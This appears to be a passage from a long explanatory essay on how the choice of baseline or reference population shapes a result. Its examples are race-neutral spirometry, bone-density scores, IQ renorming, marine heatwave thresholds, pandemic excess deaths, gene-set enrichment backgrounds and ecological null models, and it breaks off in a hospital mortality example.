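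*A cohort study of forced vital capacity, airway obstruction, and survival* followed 9,927 people at 16 sites in several countries for almost nine years on average, and 1,120 of them died during that time. Each standard deviation increase in forced vital capacity was associated with a 44% lower death rate in men and a 28% lower rate in women. This relationship probably did not vary between regions, which makes it harder to dismiss low lung volumes in parts of Asia and Africa as a local peculiarity. However, the researchers compared people within each site, and people with larger lungs could outlive their neighbours everywhere even if some harmless factor lowered a whole region's average. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare the risk of people in different regions who have the same lung volume, and account for other differences between the regions.

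The nearly equal accuracy in the Harvard comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks. The data on new asthma and COPD came from the U.K. Biobank, a large British health study whose participants were 95% White. In about nine in ten random pairs of participants, both would therefore be White, and changing the norm barely affects how the two rank. The methods also performed about equally in the more racially mixed American surveys, so neither is likely to be much better overall. At the 5th-percentile cut-off, the team found that GLI Global flagged more Black people who had health problems and also more who did not.

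The most direct check is to follow the people whose label changes. Vyas and colleagues did this with the records of 24,662 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital who had taken the test at least twice. Among 988 Black patients, 110 had an FEV1 that was normal under the old equations and abnormal under GLI Global. Their FEV1 fell by 2.06% a year, closer to the rate for Black patients whom both methods called abnormal (1.89%) than to the rate for those whom both called normal (1.59%). White patients who changed from abnormal to normal declined by 1.82% a year, closer to the rate for White patients whom both methods called normal (1.97%) than to the rate for those whom both called abnormal (2.45%).

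Vyas and colleagues take this as a sign that the new labels are accurate, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The study had only 110 relabelled Black patients, so their true decline could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.64% to 3.47% a year. The FVC results also fit the new labels less well, since the relabelled Black patients declined about as slowly as the normal ones. The researchers suggest that the sickest patients may have died or dropped out, which would make the abnormal groups look more stable than they were. A larger study that also recorded deaths could test that explanation.

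Genetic ancestry and environment both affect lung function, according to the *Pediatric Pulmonology* review, so each norm probably mislabels some people. Comparing children of different ancestry who grow up with similar air, housing and nutrition would help show how much of the gap is harmless. But even a precise answer would not determine the best cut-off, because how much harm a mistake does depends on the decision. Zavorsky and colleagues describe an experiment in which surgeons were less likely to recommend a potentially curative lung cancer operation for Black patients after seeing race-neutral results. Some of those patients might have lost their best chance of a cure, while others might have avoided an operation their lungs could not withstand. The experiment measured recommendations rather than outcomes, so we can't know from it which happened more often. In *Author Reply*, Cooper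 and Stanojevic (2026) treat the limits of all reference equations as a reason to re-examine decisions that depend on a threshold.

### What doctors and regulators have done

The American Thoracic Society, the professional body for lung specialists, recommended GLI Global in 2023. A workshop it held in 2021 had ended without a consensus, and UCSF Health reports that the participants kept discussing the evidence for nearly two more years. The Society holds that anyone who wants to keep using race must prove that doing so has a benefit. It also accepts that specialists have not yet agreed on the ideal reference population.

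Many specialists support the change. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, a national survey, 64% of respondents preferred race-neutral equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones. Some supporters may not understand how the new equation would change results. *From Recommendation to Reality*, a commentary, notes that only half of the clinicians surveyed correctly answered two questions about this. It adds that doctors still judge lung volumes and the transfer of gas into the blood against data from European populations only. In the same visit, a patient can therefore have one result judged against a pooled norm and another against a European one.

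Regulations have changed more slowly. Khazanchi and colleagues reported in July 2025 that the Department of Veterans Affairs and two federal agencies for workplace safety still required race-based equations in some programmes, although federal anti-discrimination rules that took effect that May could put hospitals at risk if they kept using them. The editors of the American Medical Association's guide had adopted a race-neutral proposal in 2024, but had not yet added it to the published edition. Khazanchi and colleagues acknowledge that some workers will lose compensation, and suggest accepting the old equations for a limited time to soften the change.

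KFF, an American health policy organisation, reports in *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) that by November 2026 a growing number of medical specialties and institutions had moved away from race-based tools. International agreement is harder to reach. Europa Press' *Un consenso internacional fija los 10 factores que deben registrarse* (2026) reports that 27 experts agreed on ten facts that clinics should record with every spirometry test, including age, height, smoking and current symptoms, but not ethnicity. Judith Garcia-Aymerich, who presented the results, said the omission did not make ethnicity irrelevant, and that such factors are difficult to define and measure consistently around the world.

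### Bone density and the young-adult standard

Lung function norms take age into account, so doctors compare an eighty-year-old woman with healthy women her age, but they usually compare her bone density with that of women in their twenties.

A scanner measures how much mineral the bone contains per square centimetre. The T-score is the number of standard deviations between the patient's value and the average for healthy young adults. The Z-score uses the same formula, but the reference population is people of the patient's age and sex. In 1994 a World Health Organization study group defined osteoporosis in women past the menopause as a T-score of −2.5 or lower. Doctors call scores between −1 and −2.5 low bone mass, or osteopenia. A Z-score of −2 or lower is below the expected range for the patient's age.

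Suppose a woman of eighty has a hip bone density of 0.55 grams per square centimetre. Suppose also that young women average 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.12, and women of eighty average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.11. These are round figures for illustration.

T = (0.55 − 0.86) / 0.12 = −2.6

Z = (0.55 − 0.60) / 0.11 = −0.5

She has osteoporosis by the first score, yet about a third of women her age have even less dense bones.

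Doctors diagnose her by the T-score because thin bones break just as easily when other women her age have them too. Nearly everyone loses bone with age, and fractures become much more common. If doctors used a Z-score cut-off of −2.5, they would diagnose about 0.6% of women at both fifty and eighty, which would hide the rise in risk. The WHO group chose a T-score of −2.5 partly because it classed about 30% of white women past the menopause as having osteoporosis, which was close to their lifetime risk of breaking a hip, wrist or vertebra.

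The argument against group-specific lung norms also applies to age, because a loss can be common in a group and still be harmful. The argument is easier to accept for bone because researchers can follow the same people as they lose density and then break bones. Comparing a patient's lungs with those of people the same age is reasonable when a doctor wants to know whether the patient has a disease on top of ordinary ageing.

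Bone clinics also use the Z-score for that purpose. If an old woman's density is very low even for her age, the doctor may look for a cause other than age, such as steroid drugs or a hormone disorder. Doctors also use Z-scores for children, who have not yet built up their full adult bone mass, so a healthy eight-year-old could have an alarming T-score.

The young-adult standard does not fully measure fracture risk. An eighty-year-old woman is more likely to break a bone than a fifty-year-old with the same T-score, partly because she is more likely to fall. Doctors therefore often combine bone density with age and other risk factors to estimate a patient's chance of a fracture over the next ten years.

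### Renewing the norms of an intelligence test

A reference population can also go out of date. Publishers of intelligence tests set the scale so that a sample of people of the same age has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of about 70 or lower, two standard deviations below the average, is one of the usual criteria for intellectual disability. During the twentieth century, performance on these tests improved by about three points per decade in the United States, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Children who took an old test were therefore compared with an earlier, weaker sample, and their scores came out too high.

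Publishers correct this by testing a new sample and resetting the average to 100. In 2003 the psychologists Tomoe Kanaya, Matthew Scullin and Stephen Ceci reported the effect on American schoolchildren, using records from nine sites around the country where schools had tested the same children more than once. Children with scores near or a little below the cut-off lost an average of 5.6 points when the second test had new norms. They were also more likely to be classed as intellectually disabled than similar children who took the old version twice.

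A loss of this size can more than double the number of children below the line. If the true average has risen to 105 on the old norms, about 1.0% of children score below 70. After the publisher resets the average to 100, about 2.3% do, although no child has become less able. In the United States the classification affects special education and disability benefits, and since a Supreme Court ruling in 2002 it can determine whether a convicted murderer may be executed. A child tested just before the new edition came out could miss special teaching that the same performance would have qualified them for a year later.

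## The period a trend is measured against

When the publisher of an intelligence test resets the average to 100, it moves the baseline to keep up with a trend. Scientists who study the oceans have to decide whether to do the same. The sea is warming, so a week warm enough to be extraordinary in 1985 may be ordinary now, and whether they call it extreme depends on the years they compare it with.

A marine heatwave is a prolonged spell of unusually warm sea. Most researchers follow a definition that the marine scientist Alistair Hobday and others proposed in 2016. For each place and time of year, they take the temperatures from a reference period, usually 30 years long, and find the 90th percentile, the temperature that only one day in ten exceeded. If the sea stays above that threshold for at least five days, they call it a heatwave. The threshold changes with the seasons, so a heatwave can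 happen in winter.

Marine heatwaves can do great damage. *Marine heatwaves need clear definitions so coastal communities can adapt* (Amaya, Jacox and colleagues, 2023) describes "The Blob", an area of the northeast Pacific more than three times the size of Texas that warmed by nearly 3°C in 2013. Over 18 months, the warm water spread along the coast from Alaska to Mexico. Seabirds starved, cod stocks collapsed and tuna moved as far north as Alaska.

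### A rising average and a fixed threshold

Suppose that early August temperatures at one place follow the normal curve. The 90th percentile then lies 1.28 standard deviations above the average. If the average later rises by d standard deviations and the threshold stays where it was, the share of days above it is

share = P(Z > 1.28 − d)

where Z is a value drawn at random from a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After a rise of one standard deviation, the old threshold is only 0.28 above the new average, and 39% of days exceed it. After a rise of two, the threshold is below the new average, and most days exceed it.

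| Rise in the average | Days above the old threshold | Days above a threshold twice as far from the old average | Days above a threshold that keeps pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1 standard deviation | 39% | 6% | 10% |
| 2 standard deviations | 76% | 29% | 10% |
| 3 standard deviations | 96% | 67% | 10% |

The weather is no more variable in the last row than in the first. Oceanographers call the near-permanent heatwave in the last row saturation. As the sea approaches saturation, heatwaves merge, so their number falls. The third column corresponds to a more severe category of heatwave that Hobday and others introduced in 2018. Using this category delays saturation but doesn't prevent it.

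This calculation depends on the size of the warming relative to normal variation, so saturation is a smaller problem on land. Amaya and colleagues note that heatwaves are typically about 5°C warmer than usual on land, compared with 1°C to 2°C at sea, so the same amount of warming turns far more ordinary days into heatwave days at sea.

### Four ways to choose the years

*Baseline matters* (Smith, Sen Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the baselines that researchers use for marine heatwaves. A fixed baseline keeps one reference period for the whole analysis. Many studies use 1982 to 2011, the first 30 full years of satellite measurements. This baseline flags any day that is warm by the standards of those years, whether the cause is a temporary rise in temperature or decades of warming.

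With a shifting baseline, researchers recalculate the threshold each year, typically from the previous 30 years. The threshold follows changes in both the average and the spread, so it flags days that are warm by recent standards. In a warming sea it still lags, because the previous 30 years were cooler on average than the present. In simulated temperatures with a gradually accelerating trend, Smith and colleagues found that a shifting baseline flagged about 15% of days in 1931 and 20% by 2100. For normally distributed temperatures, the share reaches 15% when the current average is only 0.25 standard deviations above that of the reference years. The first 30 years of data also have no threshold, so the satellite record, which starts in 1982, yields no heatwaves before 2012.

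To use a detrended baseline, researchers estimate the long-term warming, subtract it from the temperatures, and apply a fixed threshold to what remains. The share of flagged days stays at 10% as long as the spread stays the same. If the spread doubles, the share rises to about 26%, whereas a shifting baseline that had fully caught up would still flag 10%, because its threshold would have moved out with the spread. A detrended baseline therefore suits someone who wants to know whether sea temperatures are becoming more variable as well as higher. But the estimate of the warming has to be accurate. Subtracting a straight line from a trend that curves upwards leaves some of the warming in the data, and researchers may mistake it for extra heatwaves.

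The World Meteorological Organization recommends updating the baseline periodically. Forecasters move the reference period forward every ten years, most recently to 1991–2020, and keep the threshold fixed in between, so they count warming since the reference period but not before it. Each update causes a jump, as a new edition of an intelligence test does, and a temperature that was extreme the day before can be ordinary the day after. For comparisons over many decades, the organization also recommends reporting results against 1961–1990.

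The choice of baseline already makes a large difference in the Mediterranean, which is warming quickly. *Assessing marine heat waves in the Mediterranean Sea* (2023) found an average of 89 heatwave days a year between 2002 and 2021 when temperatures were measured against 1982–2001, but 43 when each year was measured against the 20 years before it. The fixed-baseline count grew by about five days a year, while the moving-baseline count had no significant trend. In nine in ten climate models, the fixed-baseline count reaches about 189 days or more by 2050, even if the world cuts emissions rapidly.

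### The dispute over the word "heatwave"

Amaya and colleagues, members of a task force at the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA, want scientists to reserve the term "marine heatwave" for events above a shifting baseline. They suggest "total heat exposure" for the combination of heatwaves and long-term warming. They compare heatwaves to storm surges and long-term warming to sea level rise. Both raise the water, but coastal towns prepare for them differently.

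A fishing fleet can wait out a short hot spell in port, but if the water is permanently warmer it may need new fishing grounds, permits and gear. NOAA scientists who used a fixed baseline reported that the Gulf of Maine was in a heatwave for more than 80% of 2021. The gulf has warmed by more than 0.3°C per decade, so much of that 80% may be due to this long-term trend. A manager who didn't know this could mistake the warming for a series of short, intense heatwaves and plan for those. Amaya and colleagues also worry that people will stop paying attention to warnings about extreme heat if the sea is always classified as extreme.

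Alex Sen Gupta and others defended the fixed baseline later in 2023. According to Smith and colleagues, they argued that changing the terminology would confuse the public, because most studies already use a fixed baseline, and would obscure the link between damage to marine life and the increasing time the sea spends above historical temperatures. The case for a fixed baseline rests on the idea that many organisms have a temperature limit that does not change with the climate. Researchers put the dangerous temperature for the seagrass *Posidonia oceanica* around the Balearic Islands at roughly 28°C, so a meadow there at 29°C is in danger even if 29°C has become normal for August.

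Reports of harm have increased, as expected if this argument is right. Smith and colleagues cite mass deaths of marine animals, coral bleaching and fishery closures, including the first closure of Alaska's $150 million Bering Sea snow crab fishery, in 2022. Heatwave counts from a fixed baseline have also increased, while counts that leave out long-term warming do not show the same general rise. This shows that warming matters, but it is weaker evidence about heatwaves, because anything that increases with warming would match the rising damage equally well.

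The 90th percentile of 1982–2011 is also not any organism's limit. In February it may be more than ten degrees below the temperature that harms seagrass. A researcher who knows the limit can use it directly, without a reference period. A fixed baseline can substitute for an unknown limit, and it works best for species that adapt slowly. Generations last hours in some microbes and decades in whales, so microbes might adapt to a warmer sea within a few years, while whales would not have had time to. Amaya and colleagues add that the speed of warming matters. Sardines may adapt to a slow rise but not to a sudden shock, whereas some corals may recover from a shock but not from constant heat.

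In practice, most studies use a fixed baseline. Smith and colleagues found that 96 of the first 100 Google Scholar results for "marine heatwaves" used only a fixed baseline, two used only a detrended one, and two compared both. They offer this as a rough indication. A search ranked by relevance isn't a random sample, and it may favour older, much-cited papers. The survey is also weak evidence about which baseline is better, since researchers often copy an earlier definition to keep their results comparable.

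The two sides are answering different questions. A fixed baseline shows whether the sea is warmer than it was in a particular period, which is useful to someone worried about a reef that developed in those conditions. A moving baseline shows whether this week is unusual compared with recent years, which is useful to a fishing crew that has already adjusted to the warming. The two results don't contradict each other, and the remaining disagreement is about which one should be called a "marine heatwave". Amaya and Sen Gupta both later contributed to *Baseline matters*, which uses the term for every baseline because its contributors could not agree on a narrower meaning.

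### Expected deaths in the pandemic

Counting the deaths that Covid-19 caused also requires a baseline from earlier years. Official counts miss people who died without a test, and countries certify causes of death differently, so researchers often estimate excess deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) defines these as deaths from all causes minus the number expected without the crisis. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) put excess deaths worldwide at 14.83 million for 2020 and 2021, compared with 5.42 million reported Covid deaths.

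Unlike the baselines in the heatwave dispute, baselines for pandemic deaths are all meant to estimate the same thing, which is how many people would have died without the pandemic. Nobody can observe that number, but some baselines estimate it better than others. The average of the previous few years is a poor estimate if deaths were already rising or falling.

In Germany, the number of people aged 80 and over grew from 4.8 million in 2016 to 5.8 million in 2020, which raised the expected number of deaths. The death rate at any given age was falling, however, which lowered it. Kowall, Standl and colleagues (2021), in *Excess mortality due to Covid-19?*, allowed for ageing by applying death rates for each age group to the population of 2020. They did this once with the average rates of 2016–2019 and once with rates that continued the downward trend.

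| Deaths in 2020 | Compared with average rates of 2016–2019 | Compared with projected rates for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.4% fewer than expected | 0.9% more |
| Sweden | 3.0% more | 8.3% more |
| Spain | 14.8% more | 15.8% more |

The projection turned a small deficit in Germany into a small excess and nearly tripled the excess in Sweden. It barely affected Spain, where death rates had fallen least. Sweden became a test case in the argument over lockdowns because its restrictions were comparatively light. Its losses in 2020 can look mild or substantial, depending on whether one assumes that death rates would have kept falling.

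WHO's first estimates of excess deaths, published in May 2022, show how a projection can go wrong. They covered 2020 and 2021 together and usually based expected deaths on data from 2015–2019. The researchers revised the figures for Germany and Sweden after outside experts questioned the German one.

| Excess deaths, 2020–2021 | Original estimate (95% interval) | Revised estimate (95% interval) |
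|---|---|---|
| Germany | 195,000 (161,000 to 229,000) | 122,000 (101,000 to 143,000) |
| Sweden | 11,300 (9,900 to 12,700) | 13,400 (11,700 to 15,200) |

Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, trace the German error to two decisions. WHO had scaled up the German counts for 2016 to 2018 to account for deaths it thought had gone unregistered, which made 2019 look like a dip. The researchers then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, to the yearly totals. The curve followed the dip, so the expected deaths for 2020 and 2021 were too low and the excess too high. They corrected this by using the original counts and a straight line. For Sweden, WHO had scaled up the 2019 count and applied the same adjustment to the pandemic years. This raised the expected deaths by more than the actual ones and made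 the excess too small.

Germany had about two million deaths in those two years, so the revision changed the expected number by less than 4%, but it removed 37% of the excess. Excess deaths are a small difference between two large numbers, so a slight error in the baseline causes a large error in the result. The original and revised intervals for Germany do not overlap. These intervals account for uncertainty within the chosen model, but not for the possibility that the data adjustment or the type of curve was wrong.

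Researchers disagree about how much of the error the spline caused. Msemburi and colleagues report that with unadjusted data, the spline and the straight line give similar results for both countries. Ferenci (2023), in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations*, fitted a spline to unadjusted German data and found that it still turned downwards after 2019. Ferenci then tested the common methods on 1,000 simulated sets of death counts, for which the right answer was known. Averaging earlier years was the worst method in almost every case. A straight line could do very well, but its accuracy depended heavily on the starting year. Splines worked well if they were not too flexible.

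The German figure has continued to change. *Reports of deaths are an exaggeration* gives the total in a later WHO dataset as 101,505, and Ferenci cites an independent estimate of 85,123.

Baselines also become less reliable the further researchers extend them. In *Excess mortality or excessive assumptions?*, Kucharski discusses an estimate that Sweden has had fewer deaths than expected over six years, and doubts that more Swedes would have died without the pandemic. The projected baseline may have been too high by the end. Moving the baseline forward, as oceanographers do, would not solve the problem, because a five-year average for judging 2023 would cover 2018 to 2022 and so include pandemic deaths in the expected number.

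## Background lists and random models

The expected number of deaths in the pandemic came from the records of earlier years, but biologists often need an expected number where no earlier record exists. Suppose an experiment finds 500 genes in liver tissue whose activity changed after a treatment, and 15 of them belong to a set of 200 genes that help the body process fats. To judge whether 15 is a lot, biologists calculate how many genes from that set a random draw of 500 would contain on average. The answer depends on the collection of genes they draw from, called the background.

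The calculation works like the one for a poker hand, with the background as the deck. The probability that a random list shares at least k genes with the set is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ [C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i)] / C(N, n)

where the sum runs over every i from k up to n or K, whichever is smaller. N is the number of genes in the background, K is the number of those that belong to the set, and n is the length of the list. X is the overlap between the set and a random list, and k is the overlap in the real one. C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things from a. C(N, n) therefore counts all the possible lists. C(K, i) counts the ways to choose i genes from the set, and C(N − K, n − i) counts the ways to fill the rest of the list from outside it, so their product is the number of lists with an overlap of exactly i. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric test, and it is one form of Fisher's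 exact test. The average overlap in a random draw is nK/N.

Here is the calculation for the same list and two backgrounds.

| | All genes | Genes active in the liver |
|---|---|---|
| Genes in the background (N) | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Of these, genes in the set (K) | 200 | 190 |
| Genes on the list (n) | 500 | 500 |
| Observed overlap (k) | 15 | 15 |
| Expected overlap | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| P-value | 0.00016 | 0.053 |

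An overlap this large would turn up about once in 6,000 random draws from all genes, and about once in 19 draws from the active ones. At the usual cutoff of 0.05, the overlap is highly significant against all genes but not significant against the active ones.

The gap arises because the liver uses 95% of the genes in this set but only half of all genes. A gene that is switched off before and after the treatment cannot get onto the list, so a set full of liver genes will tend to overlap more with the list in any experiment on the liver. Comparing the list with all genes wrongly attributes this extra overlap to the treatment. If the liver used only 100 of the set's 200 genes, the expected overlap would be 5 with either background. Choosing the wrong background therefore distorts the result most when the set's genes are much more or much less likely to be detectable than other genes.

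### What researchers use as the background

Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, recommend a background of all the genes that the experiment detected at a high enough level to have made the list. They accept the whole genome for studies that could detect every gene, such as studies of inherited variation. A whole-genome background causes the most trouble in experiments that measure only a few thousand genes or proteins.

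A review of 186 open-access articles from 2019 found 197 over-representation analyses, as tests of this kind are called. Only 8 were reported with a suitable background. For the other 189, the article described an unsuitable background or, more often, none at all. Some of those researchers may have used the right list without saying so, but it is unlikely that most did, because certain popular websites let users enter their list of genes but not a background.

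Wijesooriya and colleagues then varied the background in seven similar data sets. In one, from human liver cells grown with normal or high levels of glucose, 15,635 of 39,297 known genes were detectable. They searched each data set for over-represented gene sets twice, once against the detected genes and once against every known gene. To measure agreement, they divided the number of gene sets found by both analyses by the number found by at least one. The average was 0.44, which means that if each analysis had found 100 sets, about 61 would have been the same. Using the wrong background changed the results more than leaving out the correction for testing many sets at once. The researchers do not know how many of the published conclusions would change with a better background.

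Software can also change the background without the user's knowledge. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, found that some programs discard every gene that belongs to none of the sets in the chosen library. The KEGG library contains 2,727 genes and Gene Ontology contains 19,428, so how much the background shrinks depends on the library.

Suppose that 6,000 of the 10,000 active liver genes appear somewhere in the library, and that the test counts only those genes. If 300 of the 500 genes on the list are among them, the expected overlap stays at 9.5, because the list and the background have shrunk in the same proportion. But well-studied genes may be more common on the list than in the background. If 350 of the listed genes appear in the library, the expected overlap rises to 11.1 and the p-value rises from 0.053 to 0.14.

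When Ziemann and colleagues restored the unclassified genes that the programs had discarded from seven real data sets, the number of significant sets typically rose by 31% to 94%. In one data set, the number of significant Gene Ontology categories rose from 8 to 54. The larger numbers are not necessarily right. The argument for restoring the genes is that the experiment measured them and they could have made the list. One could still defend discarding them, because they had no chance of being counted in any set, just as an inactive gene had no chance of making the list. In simulated data, where the right answer was known, restoring the genes helped the program find slightly more of the real effects (2.9%) but made its findings slightly less reliable (1.3%).

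### Choosing the settings that give a result

The background is one of many settings a researcher chooses in a gene set analysis. Others include the gene set library, the method for deciding which genes changed, and the level below which a gene counts as undetected. In *To Tweak or Not to Tweak*, Wünsch, Sauer and colleagues measured how much a researcher could gain by trying several options and keeping the one that gave the result they liked best.

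One of their data sets recorded gene activity in cells from 69 Nigerian men and women. They shuffled the labels "male" and "female" at random among the samples ten times, so any difference between the two groups was due to luck and any significant gene set was a false positive. They then imitated a well-meaning researcher who goes through the settings one at a time, keeping whichever option yields the most significant gene sets. In one shuffled data set, changing a single setting in a popular program raised the number of significant sets from 0 to 40. In another, a related program reported 12 sets with its default settings and 196 after the adjustments.

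Those two programs rank all the genes and check whether a set's members cluster near the top or bottom. Over-representation tests were much harder to manipulate. Two of them never reported a significant set in the shuffled data, and a third did so in only a few cases. This is reassuring but may not generalise, because few genes pass the first test when the labels are random, which leaves almost no list to analyse. With the real labels, switching the method for deciding which genes had changed took the third program from 0 significant sets to 26. Changing the background moved one chosen set from about the top 31% of the ranking to the top 17%.

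Wünsch and colleagues have no data on how often researchers do this, but they suspect it is not rare. They advise reporting the results of several reasonable analyses, or choosing the method before looking at the main results.

### Compared with other genes, or with no effect

Even with a perfect background, two researchers can mean different things when they say a gene set is unaffected. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, distinguish two null hypotheses. The competitive null is that genes in the set change at most as often as genes outside it, and the self-contained null is that no gene in the set changes.

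Suppose a harsh drug alters 3,000 of 10,000 active genes, including 60 of the 200 in a set. That is 30% in both cases, so a competitive test finds nothing unusual. A self-contained test compares the 60 with the number that would appear to change if the drug did nothing, which is about 10 at a cutoff of 0.05, so the result is highly significant. Both results are correct, because the drug affects the set, but no more than it affects other genes.

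A self-contained test will usually flag more sets than a competitive test, because its null hypothesis is stricter. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis*, a review, reports comparisons in which self-contained methods detected more sets. This is a poor reason to prefer them if the researcher wants to know what is special about a set. For example, researchers comparing a tumour with healthy tissue may expect every set to contain some genes that differ, so they learn little from rejecting the self-contained hypothesis. However, a competitive test cannot be applied to the set of all genes, because no genes are left to compare it with.

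Goeman and Bühlmann nevertheless recommend self-contained tests, mainly because of how competitive tests usually obtain their p-values. The hypergeometric formula treats genes as independent draws from an urn. Repeating that draw would mean sampling new genes from the same people, but a biologist who repeats a study measures the same genes in new people. A tiny p-value from the formula is therefore no assurance that the finding would hold in other patients. One group of researchers claimed that their version of the method could give meaningful results without repeated measurements, which is true only of the imaginary urn experiment.

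The activity of genes that work together tends to rise and fall together, so these genes are not independent. Goeman and Bühlmann simulated two groups of 10 people, with 10,000 genes divided into 100 sets and no real difference between the groups in any gene. Within each set, they gave every pair of genes the same correlation.

| Correlation within a set | Sets with a p-value below 0.01 | Sets with a p-value below 0.001 |
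|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 12% | 9.7% |

If the test worked properly, these shares would be at most 1% and 0.1%. When the genes in a set are correlated, a chance difference between the two groups of people can push many over the cutoff at once. The formula treats this single coincidence as many separate ones.

### Shuffling the data

Instead of using an urn model, researchers can shuffle the real data. To test a gene set, they shuffle the labels that show who received the treatment, recalculate the result, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a result at least as extreme as the real one. Each person's measurements stay together, which preserves the correlations between genes. Hung, Yang and colleagues, in *Gene set enrichment analysis*, contrast this with shuffling the genes, which breaks those correlations,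 and note that the two methods often lead to different conclusions.

Shuffling labels requires enough samples. Many gene experiments, including the liver-cell study, have three treated samples and three untreated ones. Six samples can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so a p-value from shuffling labels can't fall below 0.05, however strong the effect. Shuffling thousands of genes has no such limit, which makes it tempting in small experiments, but the extra precision comes from treating the genes as independent.

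In both cases, the researcher has to decide what to randomize and what to keep fixed. Ecologists have argued about that decision for decades.

### The birds of the Bismarck Archipelago

In 1975 the American ecologist Jared Diamond described the birds of the Bismarck Archipelago, a group of islands off New Guinea. Some pairs of similar species formed a checkerboard pattern, in which no island had both. Diamond took this as a sign that the species competed and kept each other out.

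Four years later, the ecologists Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff replied that chance could produce many such pairs. If two species each live on only 2 of 20 islands, and each settles at random, they will share no island about 81% of the time. An archipelago with many rare birds will therefore have many checkerboards even without competition. To estimate how many, Connor and Simberloff built a null model. They wrote each fauna as a table with a row for each species, a column for each island, and a 1 wherever a species was present. They then shuffled the 1s at random, keeping the number of islands for each species and the number of species on each island the same. The real tables looked much like the shuffled ones, and Connor and Simberloff concluded that the patterns did not show competition.

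Diamond and others objected that the totals might themselves result from competition. If two species exclude each other, an island that could have held both will hold one, and a model that fixes that island's total at one already includes the effect of that exclusion.

Suppose an archipelago has 10 large islands and 10 islets too small for either of two species. One species lives on five of the large islands and the other lives on the remaining five. The probability that they would share no island by chance depends heavily on how the species are shuffled, and the table gives it for three ways of shuffling.

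| What the shuffling holds fixed | Chance that the species never meet |
|---|---|
| The number of islands each species has, with all 20 islands available | 0.19 |
| The number of islands each species has, with only the 10 large ones available | 0.004 |
| The number of islands each species has and the number of species on each island | 1 |

With all 20 islands available, the pattern looks unremarkable, because the shuffling puts birds on islets where they could not survive, which makes the two species more likely to avoid each other by chance. The islets are like the genes that are switched off in the liver. With only the large islands available, there are 252 ways to place the second species, and only one of them avoids the first completely. If the number of species on each island is also fixed, every large island must hold exactly one of the two. The two species then never meet in a shuffle,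 so the test could not detect competition, however strong. A real archipelago has many other species whose positions can also change, so fixing the totals would usually weaken the test rather than disable it.

Leaving the totals free is not a safe alternative. Gotelli (2000), in *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns*, compared nine null models that differed in whether they fixed the totals for species and for islands, used them only as probabilities, or ignored them. Gotelli generated random tables based on 17 species of finch on 19 West Indian islands and counted how often each model wrongly found a pattern. The three models that fixed each species' number of islands, including a modified version of Connor and Simberloff's, did not produce excess false alarms.

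Gotelli had to define a random table before testing the models, and used four definitions because there was no prior reason to prefer one. Three of the four kept each species' number of islands fixed, which favours null models that do the same. The results still support Connor and Simberloff's point that a model must allow for rare species, or rarity will look like competition. Gotelli adds that the best model may depend on the data. Keeping each island's number of species fixed may make sense for islands of very different sizes, but for samples taken with equal effort in one field, it may be better to treat every site as equally likely to hold a species.

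The result also depends on how the pattern is measured. Counting perfect checkerboards is fragile, because one stray bird on the wrong island removes a pair from the count. Gotelli found that this count could miss real patterns in noisy data, and that a measure called the C-score performed better. The C-score multiplies the number of islands that have only the first species of a pair by the number that have only the second, and averages this product over all pairs. The two species in the example score 5 × 5 = 25. If they shared one island, they would score 4 × 4 = 16, which still shows that they mostly live apart.

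### Which species and which islands to compare

Diamond's side also complained that Connor and Simberloff had compared every species with every other, including birds that eat different food and have no reason to compete. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 5,000 pairs of species and chance alone would keep 1,000 of them apart. If competition separates 20 more, the total of 1,020 is well within the range expected by chance. But if those 20 are all among 50 pairs with similar diets, where chance would separate 10, then 30 of the 50 pairs live apart and the pattern is obvious. Researchers who narrow the comparison this way have to decide which birds are similar before looking at where they live, because otherwise they could easily pick pairs that happen to live apart.

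The argument continued long after the original papers. Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm (2011), in *Response to Collins et al. (2011)*, accused a team that included Simberloff of ignoring more than 80% of the available data, leaving out one of two archipelagos and using far too few shuffled tables. They argued that correcting these faults would have strengthened the evidence for competition. Connor, Collins and Simberloff (2013), in *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions*, returned to the claim that geographical distributions alone can reveal competition. According to a later reply by Connor and colleagues, Diamond and others criticised that paper for, among other things, analysing each archipelago separately instead of using the whole range of each pair of species, and for leaving out information on vagrants, birds that turn up on an island without settling there.

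Two species that never share an island in one archipelago may share islands in another, so the choice of region can change whether their separation looks unusual. Even a separation that is unusual under a well-chosen null model could have a cause other than competition. One species may prefer forest and the other grassland, or the two may have arrived from opposite ends of the archipelago and not yet met. A more direct test of competition would be to observe what happens when one species reaches an island where the other already lives.

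## Which members of a group stand out

The ecologists who argued about the Bismarck birds could reach different conclusions about the same species by comparing different islands. Health departments face a similar choice when they look for hospitals where too many patients die, as do banks when they look for fraudulent payments. The baseline usually comes from the other members of the group, so which hospitals or payments stand out depends on how an analyst uses those other members.

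### Observed and expected deaths

Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 patients in a year, and 19 die at hospital A and 65 at hospital B. B's death rate is more than three times as high, but B treats many more patients who were seriously ill when they arrived.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 900, of whom 9 die (1%) | 200, of whom 1 dies (0.5%) |
| High-risk patients | 100, of whom 10 die (10%) | 800, of whom 64 die (8%) |
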